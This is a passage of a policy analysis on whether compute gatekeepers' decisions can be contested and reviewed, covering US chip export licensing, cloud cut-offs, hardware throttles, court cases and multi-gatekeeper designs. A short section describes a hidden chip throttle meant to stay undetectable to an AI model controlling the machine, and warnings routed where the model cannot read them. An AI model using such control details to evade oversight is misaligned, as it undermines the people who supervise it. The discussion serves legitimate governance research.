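A gatekeeper's decision is contestable if the people it affects have a real chance of changing it by argument before it binds them. This takes four things:

- **Notice.** They learn of the rule or decision before it takes effect.
- **Reasons.** They learn why, in enough detail to dispute it.
- **A chance to answer.** They can put their own facts and arguments to whoever is deciding.
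- **An open mind.** Whoever is deciding is still free to decide otherwise.

Each part depends on the others. Suppose the agency that stopped the hospitals' training run had given them a week's notice. If the notice had given no reasons, the hospitals could only have guessed what to argue. If it had given reasons but they had no one to reply to, they could have used the week only to save their work. And if a minister had already promised the shutdown on television, even a perfect reply would not have changed the decision.

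Courts have long asked for something similar. Since *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures, English judges have held that a public body which consults must do so while its plans are still forming, explain them, allow enough time for replies and take the replies seriously. In his 1975 article *Some Kind of Hearing*, the American judge Henry Friendly listed what makes a fair hearing, and put at the top an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and the reasons for it, and a chance to argue against it.

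Contestability differs from review in its timing and in who decides. An exporter who persuades a BIS official to drop a planned refusal has contested it, while one who takes a final refusal to an outside judge is asking for review. Contesting is cheaper and can prevent the harm, but the official who planned the refusal also decides whether the objection succeeds.

It also matters whether someone is contesting a rule or how a gatekeeper applied it. Kaminski and Urban observe in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American proposals for regulating automated decisions rely mostly on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, and they argue for adding an individual right to contest particular decisions, modelled on due process. American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver landowners were entitled to a hearing when the city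 billed them for paving their street. In 1915 it held that nobody was entitled to a hearing when officials raised the valuation of all property in the city by 40%, because general rules affect too many people for individual hearings and voters can punish those who make them.

A data-centre owner in Norway contests the November 2026 rule if it argues that the 12 million TPP threshold is too low, and contests the rule's application if it argues that its customer's parent company is in Singapore, not Shanghai. Some parties can contest only the rule. For example, a company in Jakarta that BIS refuses because of Indonesia's weak export controls has few facts about itself that would help its case. The Supreme Court's point about voters doesn't apply to that company either, because it is foreign.

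### A government that writes the rule first

Most US agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones before the rule takes effect. BIS does not have to, because *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of ECRA in the U.S. Code, exempts export control from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on rule-making, hearings and judicial review. However, BIS must offer a company a hearing on the record before fining it for breaking the rules. A company accused of smuggling chips therefore has a stronger right to be heard than a law-abiding one that a new rule cuts off.

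The same section does require the administration to give one committee in each chamber of Congress advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations and to explain them. This fits Grant and Keohane's delegation model, in which those who hold power answer to those who granted it. Those whom the rule will bind have no right to this notice or explanation.

BIS released the text of the November rule on 15 November and put it into force four days later. It softened this slightly by allowing 30 days for shipments already on their way and 90 days for data centres already serving the affected customers, and it explained its reasons at some length. But if BIS is right that its 2023 wording already covered some of the compute rentals that companies made under its earlier advice, those companies got notice about three years late.

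Anyone may still comment, including foreigners, and companies can file business secrets in a confidential version. It is less clear whether the comments can change much. They go to BIS, although other parts of the government wrote the rule, and existing data centres need their licences just 29 days after comments close. In the last comparable case, BIS (2023) answered comments on the chipmaking-equipment part of its October 2022 rule more than a year after issuing it, in another interim final rule.

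The government has a serious argument for acting before it takes comments. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, records that BIS issued its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 without waiting for comments partly to prevent stockpiling. Buyers who know a ban is coming can stock up before it takes effect. BIS made a similar argument about an older series of controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Arent Fox quotes it warning of harm to national security "if exporters and reexporters were given advance notice".

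The stockpiling argument is stronger for the November rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries than for its control on data-centre use. A chip that arrived before the rule needed no licence to get in, but the data-centre control covers chips that are already installed. A Malaysian operator who filled a warehouse with H100s during a comment period would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to a company from Shanghai. BIS could probably have consulted on the data-centre control for a month with little harm, although customers might have used the month to finish a large training run.

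The exemption applies whether or not surprise serves any purpose, such as preventing stockpiling. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy for reviewing certain chip exports to China, also without prior comment, although buyers have no reason to stockpile chips that are about to become easier to buy. When BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed a different rule for another two months, it cited only the agency's statutory power to skip notice and comment.

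When there is no formal consultation, well-connected companies find other ways to object. On 20 December 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association wrote to the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser about a chip rule it knew of only from reports. The letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), did not stop BIS from issuing the AI Diffusion Rule less than four weeks later. But the rule gave companies 120 days to comply, and in May 2025, just before that period ended, a new administration dropped it. Morrison Foerster report that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The change of president probably mattered more than the letters did, but the delay let critics win before the rule had kept chips from anyone. Small companies and universities rarely hear about draft rules from journalists or write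 to senior White House officials about them.

Applicants for individual licences are in a better position. Under BIS's regulations, an official who intends to refuse a licence must first notify the applicant and give the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. This formally covers all four parts, though secrecy can leave little of the second. BIS can also avoid the procedure by extending the licence requirement. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the existing rules, and it wrote off about $4.5 billion that quarter.

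### A cloud provider that reads the law for itself

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara. India does not recognise such sanctions, and Nayara continued to operate lawfully there. On 22 July its staff lost access to their Microsoft accounts, including Outlook email and Teams.

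Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off, without notice or consultation, from its own data and from software it had paid for. It also argued that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off, and that Microsoft had acted only on its own interpretation of European rules. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July, about eight days after the cut-off, so the court never had to decide the case.

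The dispute was about office software, and a refinery can move its email to another provider, as Nayara did. A developer in the middle of a training run has more to lose in eight days. The quick ending also doesn't prove that the customer's objection worked. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about continuing the service, and a large company with lawyers and the sympathy of its government is not a typical customer.

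The case does show how a private gatekeeper behaves when the law is unclear. Microsoft faces penalties in Europe if it wrongly serves a company under sanctions, while wrongly cutting off a customer means losing its business and perhaps a lawsuit, so refusing first is the cautious choice. The November rule puts chip suppliers and data centres in the same position, because they must decide for themselves whether a customer's ownership papers are good enough. A small developer with a complicated set of shareholders may be refused in an email from a sales department and never see a government decision.

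The state could require private gatekeepers to hear their customers' objections. One model that Kaminski and Urban study is the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law on disputed credit-card charges. A cardholder has 60 days to object in writing. The bank must acknowledge the objection within 30 days and settle it within 90, and it cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A similar rule for compute might require a provider to give a week's notice and its reasons before cutting off a customer, and to keep the customer's data available during the dispute. The rule would need an exception for emergencies such as ongoing attacks. It would also need to protect providers that continue service in good faith during that week, or fear of penalties would still make cutting the customer off the safer choice.

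### A chip that refuses

An owner may not realise that hardware is restricting their use of a chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe circuits that would slow an AI chip down instead of stopping it. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an eightfold increase in the shared cache's response time cut a language model's text generation speed by 80% but barely changed how fast it processed prompts. The proposed circuits settle at the new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

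The throttle has no interface that software can see. Ma and Forzani want this because the adversary may be an AI model with full control of the machine, but the owner's diagnostic software could not detect the throttle either. An engineer would see text generation slow to a fifth of its usual speed and start looking for a bug. The order to throttle could come from a detector on the chip or from a "trusted authority" that sends a signed message, and Ma and Forzani don't specify who that authority would be. The owner would therefore not be told why the throttling happened and would have no one to appeal to.

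The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees have a related problem. A chip's owner would at least notice that a job had stopped, but she might not know whether to complain to the chip's maker, the data centre or whoever wrote the latest update to the rules. Bellovin's *Contestability* quotes 2024 White House guidance that told federal agencies to offer "timely human consideration" where practicable to people who want to appeal against an AI system's decision. The owner would have no such human review unless someone designed the system to include it.

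None of this is technically hard to supply. A design could include:

- **A warning and a trial run.** Owners could test a planned job against the rules before starting it, and the chip could warn them as they neared a limit. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a warning at 80% of that cap would give about eight days' notice.
- **A refusal record.** The chip would write down which version of which rule it applied, what it measured and what the limit was. The record could stay with the owner, so privacy would not suffer.
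- **A named addressee.** Every rule update already needs a cryptographic signature, and the record could say whose it was and how to reach them.
- **A way to say yes.** The chip would save the job and pause it, and an official could sign a permit for that job to continue.

These features create security risks. A cheat could use a trial run to learn exactly how far she can go, and thieves would want the key that signs the permits. In the case that worries Ma and Forzani, a warning might reach the model as well as its owner, so it would have to go through a channel the model cannot read, such as a separate printout in the operator's office. These risks seem worth accepting for routine limits, such as a cap on training runs, but are harder to justify for an emergency brake.

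Buterin's pause switch would at least be public. He suggested that chips could require proof that the three bodies' signatures appear on a blockchain, where anyone could see if one was missing. The blockchain would not show why a body had not signed. And since the switch applies to every chip or none, the bodies could not exempt an individual owner even if all three were convinced by the owner's case.

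### Who may object

When BIS plans to refuse a licence, it warns the applicant, normally the exporter. For a shipment of chips to Malaysia, this might be a server company in California with a hundred other customers, while the data centre that needs the chips has no right to hear from BIS. The data centre loses most from a refusal, so it should get notice too. A practical rule would be to notify every company that the licence application names as a buyer or user. The data centre's own customers are harder to include because there may be thousands, but the rule could require the provider to pass the notice on to those who rent above the threshold.

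Rivals know the market and can spot a false statement in an application, but they also gain from delay. If an established cloud company could object to each of a newcomer's licences, it could delay the newcomer for months with a few letters. US law also keeps licence applications confidential to protect trade secrets. It therefore seems better to let rivals comment on rules but not on each other's licence applications. The same goes for most independent researchers, who can help judge whether 12 million TPP is a sensible threshold but usually know little about whether a particular buyer in Johor is honest.

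If only those whom a gatekeeper refuses can object, people who oppose an approval cannot challenge it. When BIS loosened its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026, would-be sellers and buyers had no reason to complain. The people with objections thought the chips would strengthen a hostile army, or wanted the chips themselves. Only an open comment period on the rule would have let them object.

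Foreign governments have the strongest claim to a right to object that the current rules don't recognize. The Secretary of Commerce need consult only another American official before adding a country to the list of five, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS judges applications partly by how well the country enforces export controls, and only that country's government could correct a factual mistake or offer to do better. Diplomats will no doubt raise the matter anyway, but a formal right to answer would most help countries with little to bargain with.

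### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want the government to justify restrictions on computing before anyone has to object. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, covers state actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Such interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances that data centres cause.

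Montana law reverses the usual burden of proof for limits on computing. Someone who challenges an ordinary economic regulation in an American court must generally show that it has no rational basis, which almost nobody can do. If Montana capped private clusters at 1,000 chips, the state would have to show why it needed a cap and why a looser cap of 5,000 would not work. Officials who expect that question have a reason to work out the answer before they write the rule.

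The Act does less for compute governance than its name suggests. It binds Montana's state and local authorities, but not BIS or a cloud company acting on its own account. It protects only "lawful" uses, and the state might argue that a training run above a legal cap is not lawful. A later legislature can repeal or override it. It gives no one notice or a hearing, and its standard matters mainly once a dispute is in court. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed similar measures in 2025, which would not reach federal rules either. A federal version that covered ECRA would be far more important, because BIS would then have to justify choosing 12 million TPP over any higher number.

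### Scores for contestability

A regime scores 2 if it has all four parts both for its rules and for particular refusals, 1 if it has only some, and 0 if it has none. Montana's law doesn't change any of the scores because no state government runs any of the seven regimes.

The score of 2 for domestic licences is generous. It rests mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which binds a new federal agency unless Congress exempts it. That Act requires agencies to take public comment before issuing most rules, and to give prompt notice with brief grounds when they refuse an application. Applicants can answer objections largely through their exchanges with the agency during the application process, which the model bill's emergency powers could cut short. The Chip Security Act scores 1 only because any refusal resulting from a location report would probably go through BIS's ordinary licensing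 procedure.

| Regime | Contesting the rule | Contesting a particular refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | Reasons given; comments only after the rule takes effect | Applicants get reasons and 20 days to respond; their customers get nothing | 1 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The 2024 proposal went out for comment first | Largely up to the provider | 1 |
| Chip Security Act | Congress debates the bill; BIS's exemption could cover later rules | No clear right to answer a location report; ordinary licensing procedure afterwards | 1 |
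| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on who writes the rules | Automatic; no procedure described | Unspecified |
| Buterin's pause switch | No procedure described for the three bodies | Impossible, because no chip can be exempt | Unspecified, at most 1 |
| Treaty cap on training | Member states negotiate it | Developers would depend on their governments | 1 |
| Domestic licences | Comment before most rules | Notice and brief grounds; exceptions in emergencies | 2 |

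## Review of denials by an independent body

If officials refuse a company despite its objections, it needs someone else to examine their decision and undo it if it was wrong. The value of a right of review depends on five questions:

- Is the reviewer independent of the people who refused?
- What standard does the reviewer apply? A reviewer might ask whether the refusal was correct, whether it was reasonable, or only whether the law allowed it.
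- What evidence does the reviewer see, and does the company see it too?
- Can the reviewer reverse the refusal, or only criticise it?
- How long does a decision take?

A review that does badly on one of these five questions can be useless even if it does well on the other four. A judge with lifetime tenure is about as independent as anyone can be, but is little help to a company if the judge may check only whether the right official signed the denial letter. Even a perfect judgment would have come too late for the hospitals' six-week training run if it had taken two years.

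### An application from Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs a data centre in Johor and orders 2,000 H100s from a distributor in Taiwan. Under the November 2026 rule, the shipment needs a BIS licence, although neither company is American.

Buying from Taiwan gives the operator one advantage, which is that it can apply for the licence itself. Under BIS's *§ 748.4 Basic guidance related to applying for a license*, a foreign buyer may apply for a licence to move goods between two foreign countries, but only a person in the United States may apply to export from there. If the operator had ordered from California, its supplier would normally be the applicant.

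Under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on processing applications, BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, which is the total of the time limits for each stage. BIS has nine days for a first check, and then other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State, have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days, after considering anything the applicant tells the committee in person. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which has 11 days to vote. The same limits apply to a further appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and a final appeal to the President must be made within five days.

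This is a serious system of review, but only government departments can use it. The operator cannot appeal from one committee to the next.

BIS can also take longer than 90 days, because it doesn't count time spent waiting for certain answers from the applicant, checking on the buyer, or seeking assurances from a foreign government. If the Malaysian authorities prevent American officials from making a check, BIS considers that in its decision.

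Suppose the departments agree on day 39 that BIS should refuse. BIS then has five days to send the operator a notice of intent to deny. The notice must give the legal basis and the reasons, describe any changes to the application that would make BIS reconsider, and name an official who can discuss it. In this case, BIS wrongly believes that the operator's largest customer, a software company in Kuala Lumpur, belongs to a group in Shenzhen, because it has confused the customer with another company that has almost the same name.

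The operator has 20 days to answer, and sends the customer's share register. BIS must tell the operator if the answer changes its mind, but otherwise it need not reply. If the operator has heard nothing by day 89, the 45th day after the notice, the refusal becomes final "without further notice". The operator then has until day 134 to appeal. It could instead submit a new application for the same chips, which might make sense if it were willing to drop the customer, but otherwise the same officials would be reviewing an unchanged request.

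### An appeal to the head of the agency

The appeal goes to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. BIS's *Part 756* lets the Under Secretary hand the case to a deputy or another BIS official. The appeal must arrive in Washington within the 45 days, with a full written statement of why the refusal was wrong. The operator may ask for an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary can say no. At a hearing, the operator can discuss only papers it has already submitted or that the department has chosen to give it. It has to pay for a transcript if it wants one.

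This review is generous in some respects. The Under Secretary can consider any evidence, reconsider the whole case and grant the licence, and must give written reasons either way. BIS could correct its mistake in an afternoon if someone in the office compared the two company names.

But the Under Secretary is responsible for the staff who made the mistake and for the policy they were applying. In a case under the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, granting the licence might also disappoint more powerful colleagues. The Under Secretary may consult anyone and read documents that the operator has never seen, and only has to decide within "a reasonable time".

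An appeal does not suspend BIS's decision unless the Under Secretary agrees to a stay. A stay would hardly help the operator in Johor, because suspending a refusal would not give it a licence. It would matter more to a company that already has one, since BIS can revoke licences without notice.

The right to appeal is wider than the right to be told about a refusal. "Any person directly and adversely affected" may appeal, which seems to include a data centre whose Californian supplier was the applicant. However, the 45 days to appeal run from the date on the letter BIS sent to the supplier, so the data centre depends on the supplier to pass it on quickly.

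Nobody can use this procedure to challenge a regulation. The operator therefore cannot appeal against Malaysia's place on the list of five countries, though it may write to BIS at any time to ask for a change. The Under Secretary's decision on the licence is final, and the operator can then challenge it only in court.

### What Congress left to the courts

When a US agency refuses someone a permit, the applicant can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court reviews whether the agency had enough evidence, considered the important facts and explained its decision rationally, but does not decide afresh whether to grant the permit. If the agency fell short, the court normally sends the case back for a new decision. An agency that had confused two companies and ignored proof of the mistake would probably lose.

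Congress ruled out this kind of court review for most export-control decisions. The ECRA exemption that lets BIS skip public comment (50 U.S.C. § 4821) also exempts those decisions from sections 701 to 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which provide the right to sue and the standards a court applies. The Freedom of Information Act (section 552) still applies, so the operator could request BIS's file on its case. But agencies may withhold classified material and anything that another statute protects, and even a complete file would not by itself get the operator its chips.

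The only claim left to someone BIS has refused is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. American courts heard such claims long before the Administrative Procedure Act existed, but two decisions in July 2022 show how little the claims help.

The courier company FedEx brought the first case. It had paid BIS $370,000 to settle six alleged violations and later another $500,000 to settle 53 more. In the later group, BIS alleged that FedEx's software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched one on a government list, even when the address matched or nearly matched. FedEx then sued over the legal theory behind the charges, arguing that ECRA does not let BIS punish a carrier for assisting an unlawful export without showing that the carrier knew about it.

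FedEx lost in the trial court and again in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) wrote that an ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough for an *ultra vires* claim. The agency must have "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand". FedEx had argued for a less demanding test because Congress had removed only one kind of lawsuit, not all judicial review. Millett replied that such a test would restore the kind of lawsuit Congress had removed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of *ultra vires* claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a dispute about a licence to store nuclear waste.

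### A spinning mill on the Entity List

The other 2022 case concerned the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations that generally may not receive goods BIS controls without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Under BIS's regulations, the committee can add a company only if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved, or is likely to be involved, in something contrary to US security or foreign policy.

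In July 2020, BIS listed Changji Esquel, which operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Changji denied the accusation, asked BIS to take the company off the list and then sued. It wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would protect it while the case continued.

One of Changji's two main arguments was that ECRA tells the Secretary of Commerce to list companies that threaten the United States through things like weapons and terrorism, and mentions human rights only in a different part of the Act. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, answered that another clause lets the Secretary take "any other action" that is necessary to carry out the Act and not otherwise prohibited. Nothing in ECRA prohibited listing a company over human rights. He added that courts owe the executive extra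 deference on foreign affairs and national security.

Changji also argued that BIS had given no specific facts to support the accusation, although BIS's own regulation required them. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim. Even if it could, he wrote, such a claim gave the court "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation".

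The court therefore never examined whether Changji used forced labour. A mill that BIS had mistaken for a different one could have lost in the same way. The ruling came nearly two years after BIS published the listing and settled only the request for a temporary order. BIS's internal appeals would not have helped either, because they exclude decisions about removal from the Entity List. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS listed in November 2026, faces the same obstacles.

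They would also stop the operator in Johor. It complains that BIS got a fact wrong, the kind of mistake Katsas said a court may not correct. The operator would probably lose even if BIS had broken its own regulation by never sending the notice of intent to deny.

The Norwegian company that wants to rent more chips to a Shanghai developer has a better legal argument, because it could cite WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's power over rentals. But those doubts are probably not enough, because the company would need to show that BIS had broken a clear prohibition.

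BIS's lobbying for a new statute on remote access would not help much either. Changji made a similar argument about a pending bill that would have expressly required listings for serious human-rights abuses. It said the bill made sense only if existing law did not already allow such listings. Katsas replied that a bill Congress has not enacted cannot create a clear legal command.

A company could also claim that BIS violated the US constitution. ECRA's exemption does not mention such claims, and courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring them. In 2014, in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown a company the unclassified evidence against it before ordering it to sell wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. The company's owners were Chinese, but the company was American and already owned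 the wind farms.

The operator in Johor can't make such a claim, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US constitution, as the Supreme Court restated in 2020. Even American exporters may struggle, because a licence they hope to get is harder to claim as property than a wind farm they have bought. The trial court dismissed a constitutional claim by FedEx, an American company, and FedEx did not appeal on that point.

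### The Pentagon's lists

Congress did not give the Pentagon a similar exemption for its lists of companies with ties to China's armed forces. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on one of these lists, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Less than two months later, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the decision. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. Contreras noted that these technologies were becoming ordinary in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other business people had received the award. In May the department agreed to drop the listing.

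Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, was less successful. The department listed it in January 2024. While Hesai's lawsuit was under way, the department removed it from the list and immediately relisted it, giving new reasons. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing. Two months later he also upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, although he rejected several of the department's grounds.

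These cases show that judges can examine the evidence for a national-security decision, sometimes within weeks, without automatically siding with either party. Officials also seem to prepare a better file when they might be sued. Hesai remained on the list but received a fuller explanation of why.

The lawsuits over the Pentagon's lists are weaker evidence that BIS often wrongly refuses licences, or that companies would often win if they could sue over refusals. The Pentagon's lists apply a legal definition to a named company, which is familiar work for a judge. A licensing decision is more of a prediction about where chips will end up and who will use them. Xiaomi's case was also unusually strong, and companies with hopeless cases seldom sue. Even a successful lawsuit would do less for the operator in Johor than it did for Xiaomi, which only needed the listing blocked, because the operator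 would still need BIS to issue a licence.

### How many refusals, and how much silence

BIS handled 37,943 licence applications in fiscal year 2023. It took an average of 38 days to process each application and refused about 2% of them, or roughly 760. These figures cover everything BIS licenses, including machine tools and chemicals, so the refusal rate for advanced chips is probably higher. Still, if half the refused applicants had appealed to an independent body, that body would have had fewer than 400 cases in the year. A few dozen staff could probably handle them, particularly if many cases depended on simple questions such as who owns a customer.

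The refusal rate leaves out some cases that an applicant would regard as a loss. BIS returns an application "without action" if it has serious gaps that BIS cannot get corrected. An applicant may also accept a smaller sale or tighter conditions after a notice of intent to deny, and BIS then approves a request quite different from the original.

Delay can be worse than refusal, because an applicant with no answer has nothing to appeal. BIS counts the 45-day appeal period from the date on a written notice. A court can ordinarily order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but that power comes from section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the sections that ECRA makes inapplicable. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were waiting for an answer, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

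The November rule makes such delays more dangerous because it gave existing data centres only 90 days to obtain a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose own time limit for deciding is at least as long, not counting any pauses. A fairer rule would let operators that have applied continue until BIS decides.

Congress could provide that a new application counts as refused if BIS has not decided it within, say, 120 days, so that the applicant could at least appeal. The 120 days would have to include periods when the review clock is paused, or BIS could postpone an appeal by asking for more information. The deadline would not force BIS to approve any application it had not finished checking.

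### Should judges look more closely?

One argument for keeping courts out is that lawsuits could expose intelligence sources and methods. BIS may know from an intercepted message that a data centre's customer is a front for a Chinese military laboratory. If it had to defend its refusal in open court, it might reveal how it knew. A foreign government could encourage lawsuits to find out how the United States tracks smuggled chips.

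Judges also have little experience in estimating what a foreign army could do with 2,000 H100s. If BIS wrongly refuses a sale, a company loses money, but if BIS wrongly allows one, it may never get the chips back. A judge who sees only the disappointed company in court might give too little weight to the people the refusal protects.

Foreign policy also makes denials hard to review. BIS may refuse an operator partly because it wants Malaysia to police its exports better. No witness can prove that such pressure is wise, and a court order to relax it could undercut American negotiators. This is probably the best argument for giving courts a narrow role, because the choice belongs to people voters can remove.

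None of this explains why a court should be unable to correct a mistaken identity. A BIS rule already lets the government show classified information to a judge in private, without showing it to the other side. Whether a company can get a fair hearing without seeing the evidence against it is a separate, hard question. A judge also doesn't need expertise in weapons to compare two share registers, or to check whether BIS read the one the operator sent. She could accept BIS's view of how dangerous a Shenzhen-owned customer would be and still ask whether this customer was owned in Shenzhen.

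The worry about unrecoverable chips has a similar answer. A court that finds a serious mistake can leave the refusal in place and tell BIS to decide again. The chips would stay in Taiwan while BIS looked at the right company's records.

Past experience is also somewhat reassuring. As Millett recounts, earlier export-control statutes were temporary, and whenever one lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force by executive order under a law on economic emergencies, for the last time from 2001 to 2018. That law has no exemption from ordinary review like ECRA's, so exporters could probably have asked for such review during those years. Few tried, so there is little evidence of how well it would work, but its availability did not stop export control.

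The best compromise might be to let an independent body review facts and reasoning while leaving BIS to decide policy questions, such as whether the United States should sell chips to Malaysia. The body could ask whether BIS identified the parties correctly, had evidence for its claims, considered the applicant's answer and treated similar applicants alike. ECRA already allows the Commerce Department to appoint administrative law judges, so Congress would not have to create the body from nothing. These judges work inside the agency but have some legal protection from its leadership, and they could hear licence appeals as well as penalty cases. A further appeal to an ordinary court would make the arrangement more independent, and a 60-day limit would stop it from becoming another cause of delay.

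Such a body could help the operator in Johor if BIS had confused two customers. If BIS's real objection was to Malaysia's export controls, the operator would still lose, but it would at least learn that nothing was wrong with its customer and that it should take the matter up with its own government.

### Scores for review

A regime scores 2 if an independent body can reverse a refusal because the gatekeeper got the facts or the reasoning wrong. It scores 1 if it offers some review that falls short of this, and 0 if its text is complete enough to judge and gives the refused party no review.

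US export licensing barely scores 1. The Under Secretary can correct any mistake but is not independent, and the independent courts can correct almost nothing. The Chip Security Act gets the same score because it creates no appeal body of its own and would probably rely on the same licensing procedure.

For customer checks, the options for challenging a refusal depend on who refuses. The Commerce Department based its 2024 proposal on emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, so a foreign customer or a cloud provider could probably seek ordinary review if the Secretary banned an account. If the provider turned a customer away, the customer could only complain or sue for breach of contract, and cloud contracts usually give providers wide freedom to suspend accounts.

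Domestic licences score 2, even with no named appeal body, because the Administrative Procedure Act would let a refused developer sue. The case might still take a year or more, a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. The score would fall if Congress copied ECRA's exemption into the new law, which officials worried about national security might well request.

The draft treaty sets obligations between governments and gives developers no body to appeal to. National courts could perhaps hear a complaint about how their own government enforced the cap, but in China, which would lead the coalition alongside the United States, the courts are not independent of the ruling party.

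Neither hardware proposal includes an appeal body. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could work with one if it held a key for signing permits to resume a job. Buterin's pause switch would be harder to adapt because it requires all three signatures so that each signer has a veto. An appeal body that could restart the chips over one signer's objection would remove that veto.

| Regime | Who could review a refusal | Main weakness | Score |
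|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | The Under Secretary who runs BIS; courts in extreme cases | No independent body can correct a factual mistake | 1 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Courts, for bans by the Secretary | Refusals by providers are mostly a matter of contract | 1 |
| Chip Security Act | Same as export licensing | No appeal body of its own | 1 |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | No body named | A reviewer would need a key that the chips accept | Unspecified |
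| Buterin's pause switch | No body named | Review would weaken each body's veto | Unspecified |
| Treaty cap on training | No body that a developer could approach | Developers would depend on governments and national courts | 0 |
| Domestic licences | Federal courts, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Slow; Congress could remove it | 2 |

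## More than one gatekeeper

A faster appeal would only partly help the operator in Johor, because BIS alone can approve its chips. If the operator could apply to a second agency, BIS's mix-up over a customer's name would mean just a few weeks' delay and some paperwork. But a smuggler whom BIS had rightly turned away could apply to the second agency too.

People who want "plural" control over compute can therefore mean opposite things. Gatekeepers are *alternative* if approval from any one of them is enough, as when a customer whom one cloud company rejects rents from another. They are *joint* if all of them must approve, as when two officers must each turn a key to launch a missile. Alternative gatekeepers protect applicants from wrongful refusal but expose everyone else to more wrongful approvals, while joint gatekeepers do the reverse.

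### A one-in-ten chance of corruption

Suppose there are three gatekeepers, each with an independent 0.1 chance of being corrupt. A corrupt gatekeeper refuses honest applicants and approves dangerous ones.

If all three gatekeepers must approve, an honest applicant is wrongly refused unless all three are sound, so the chance of wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. A dangerous applicant is approved only if all three are corrupt, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If one approval is enough, the chance of wrongful refusal falls to 0.001 and the chance of wrongful approval rises to 0.271. If two of the three must approve, either error requires at least two corrupt gatekeepers, so each has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028.

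| Who must approve | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Any of these rules, if all three answer to one government | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row drops the assumption that the gatekeepers are independent. If they go wrong only when the government above them does, they all go wrong together, and the number who must approve makes no difference.

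Real gatekeepers usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a president successfully pressures all three at once, and each also fails on its own often enough that its total chance of failure is 0.1. The two-of-three rule then fails with probability 0.058, about twice as often as before, and adding more gatekeepers under the same pressure could not bring that below 0.05. Two fully independent gatekeepers who must both approve would do better than any number under that shared pressure, letting a dangerous applicant through with probability 0.01.

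In the United States, the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all have a say in chip export licences, but they can move together because all four answer to the same president. In April 2025 the administration announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China. It dropped the ban a few months later, and in December it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Involving four departments gave no lasting protection to Nvidia in April or to opponents of the sales in December.

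### Narrow points in the supply chain

A developer who wants to train a large model depends on a toolmaker, a fabricator, a chip designer and usually a cloud company, so these four are joint gatekeepers. If a company in one layer refuses, the developer can try one of its competitors, but some layers have hardly any competitors.

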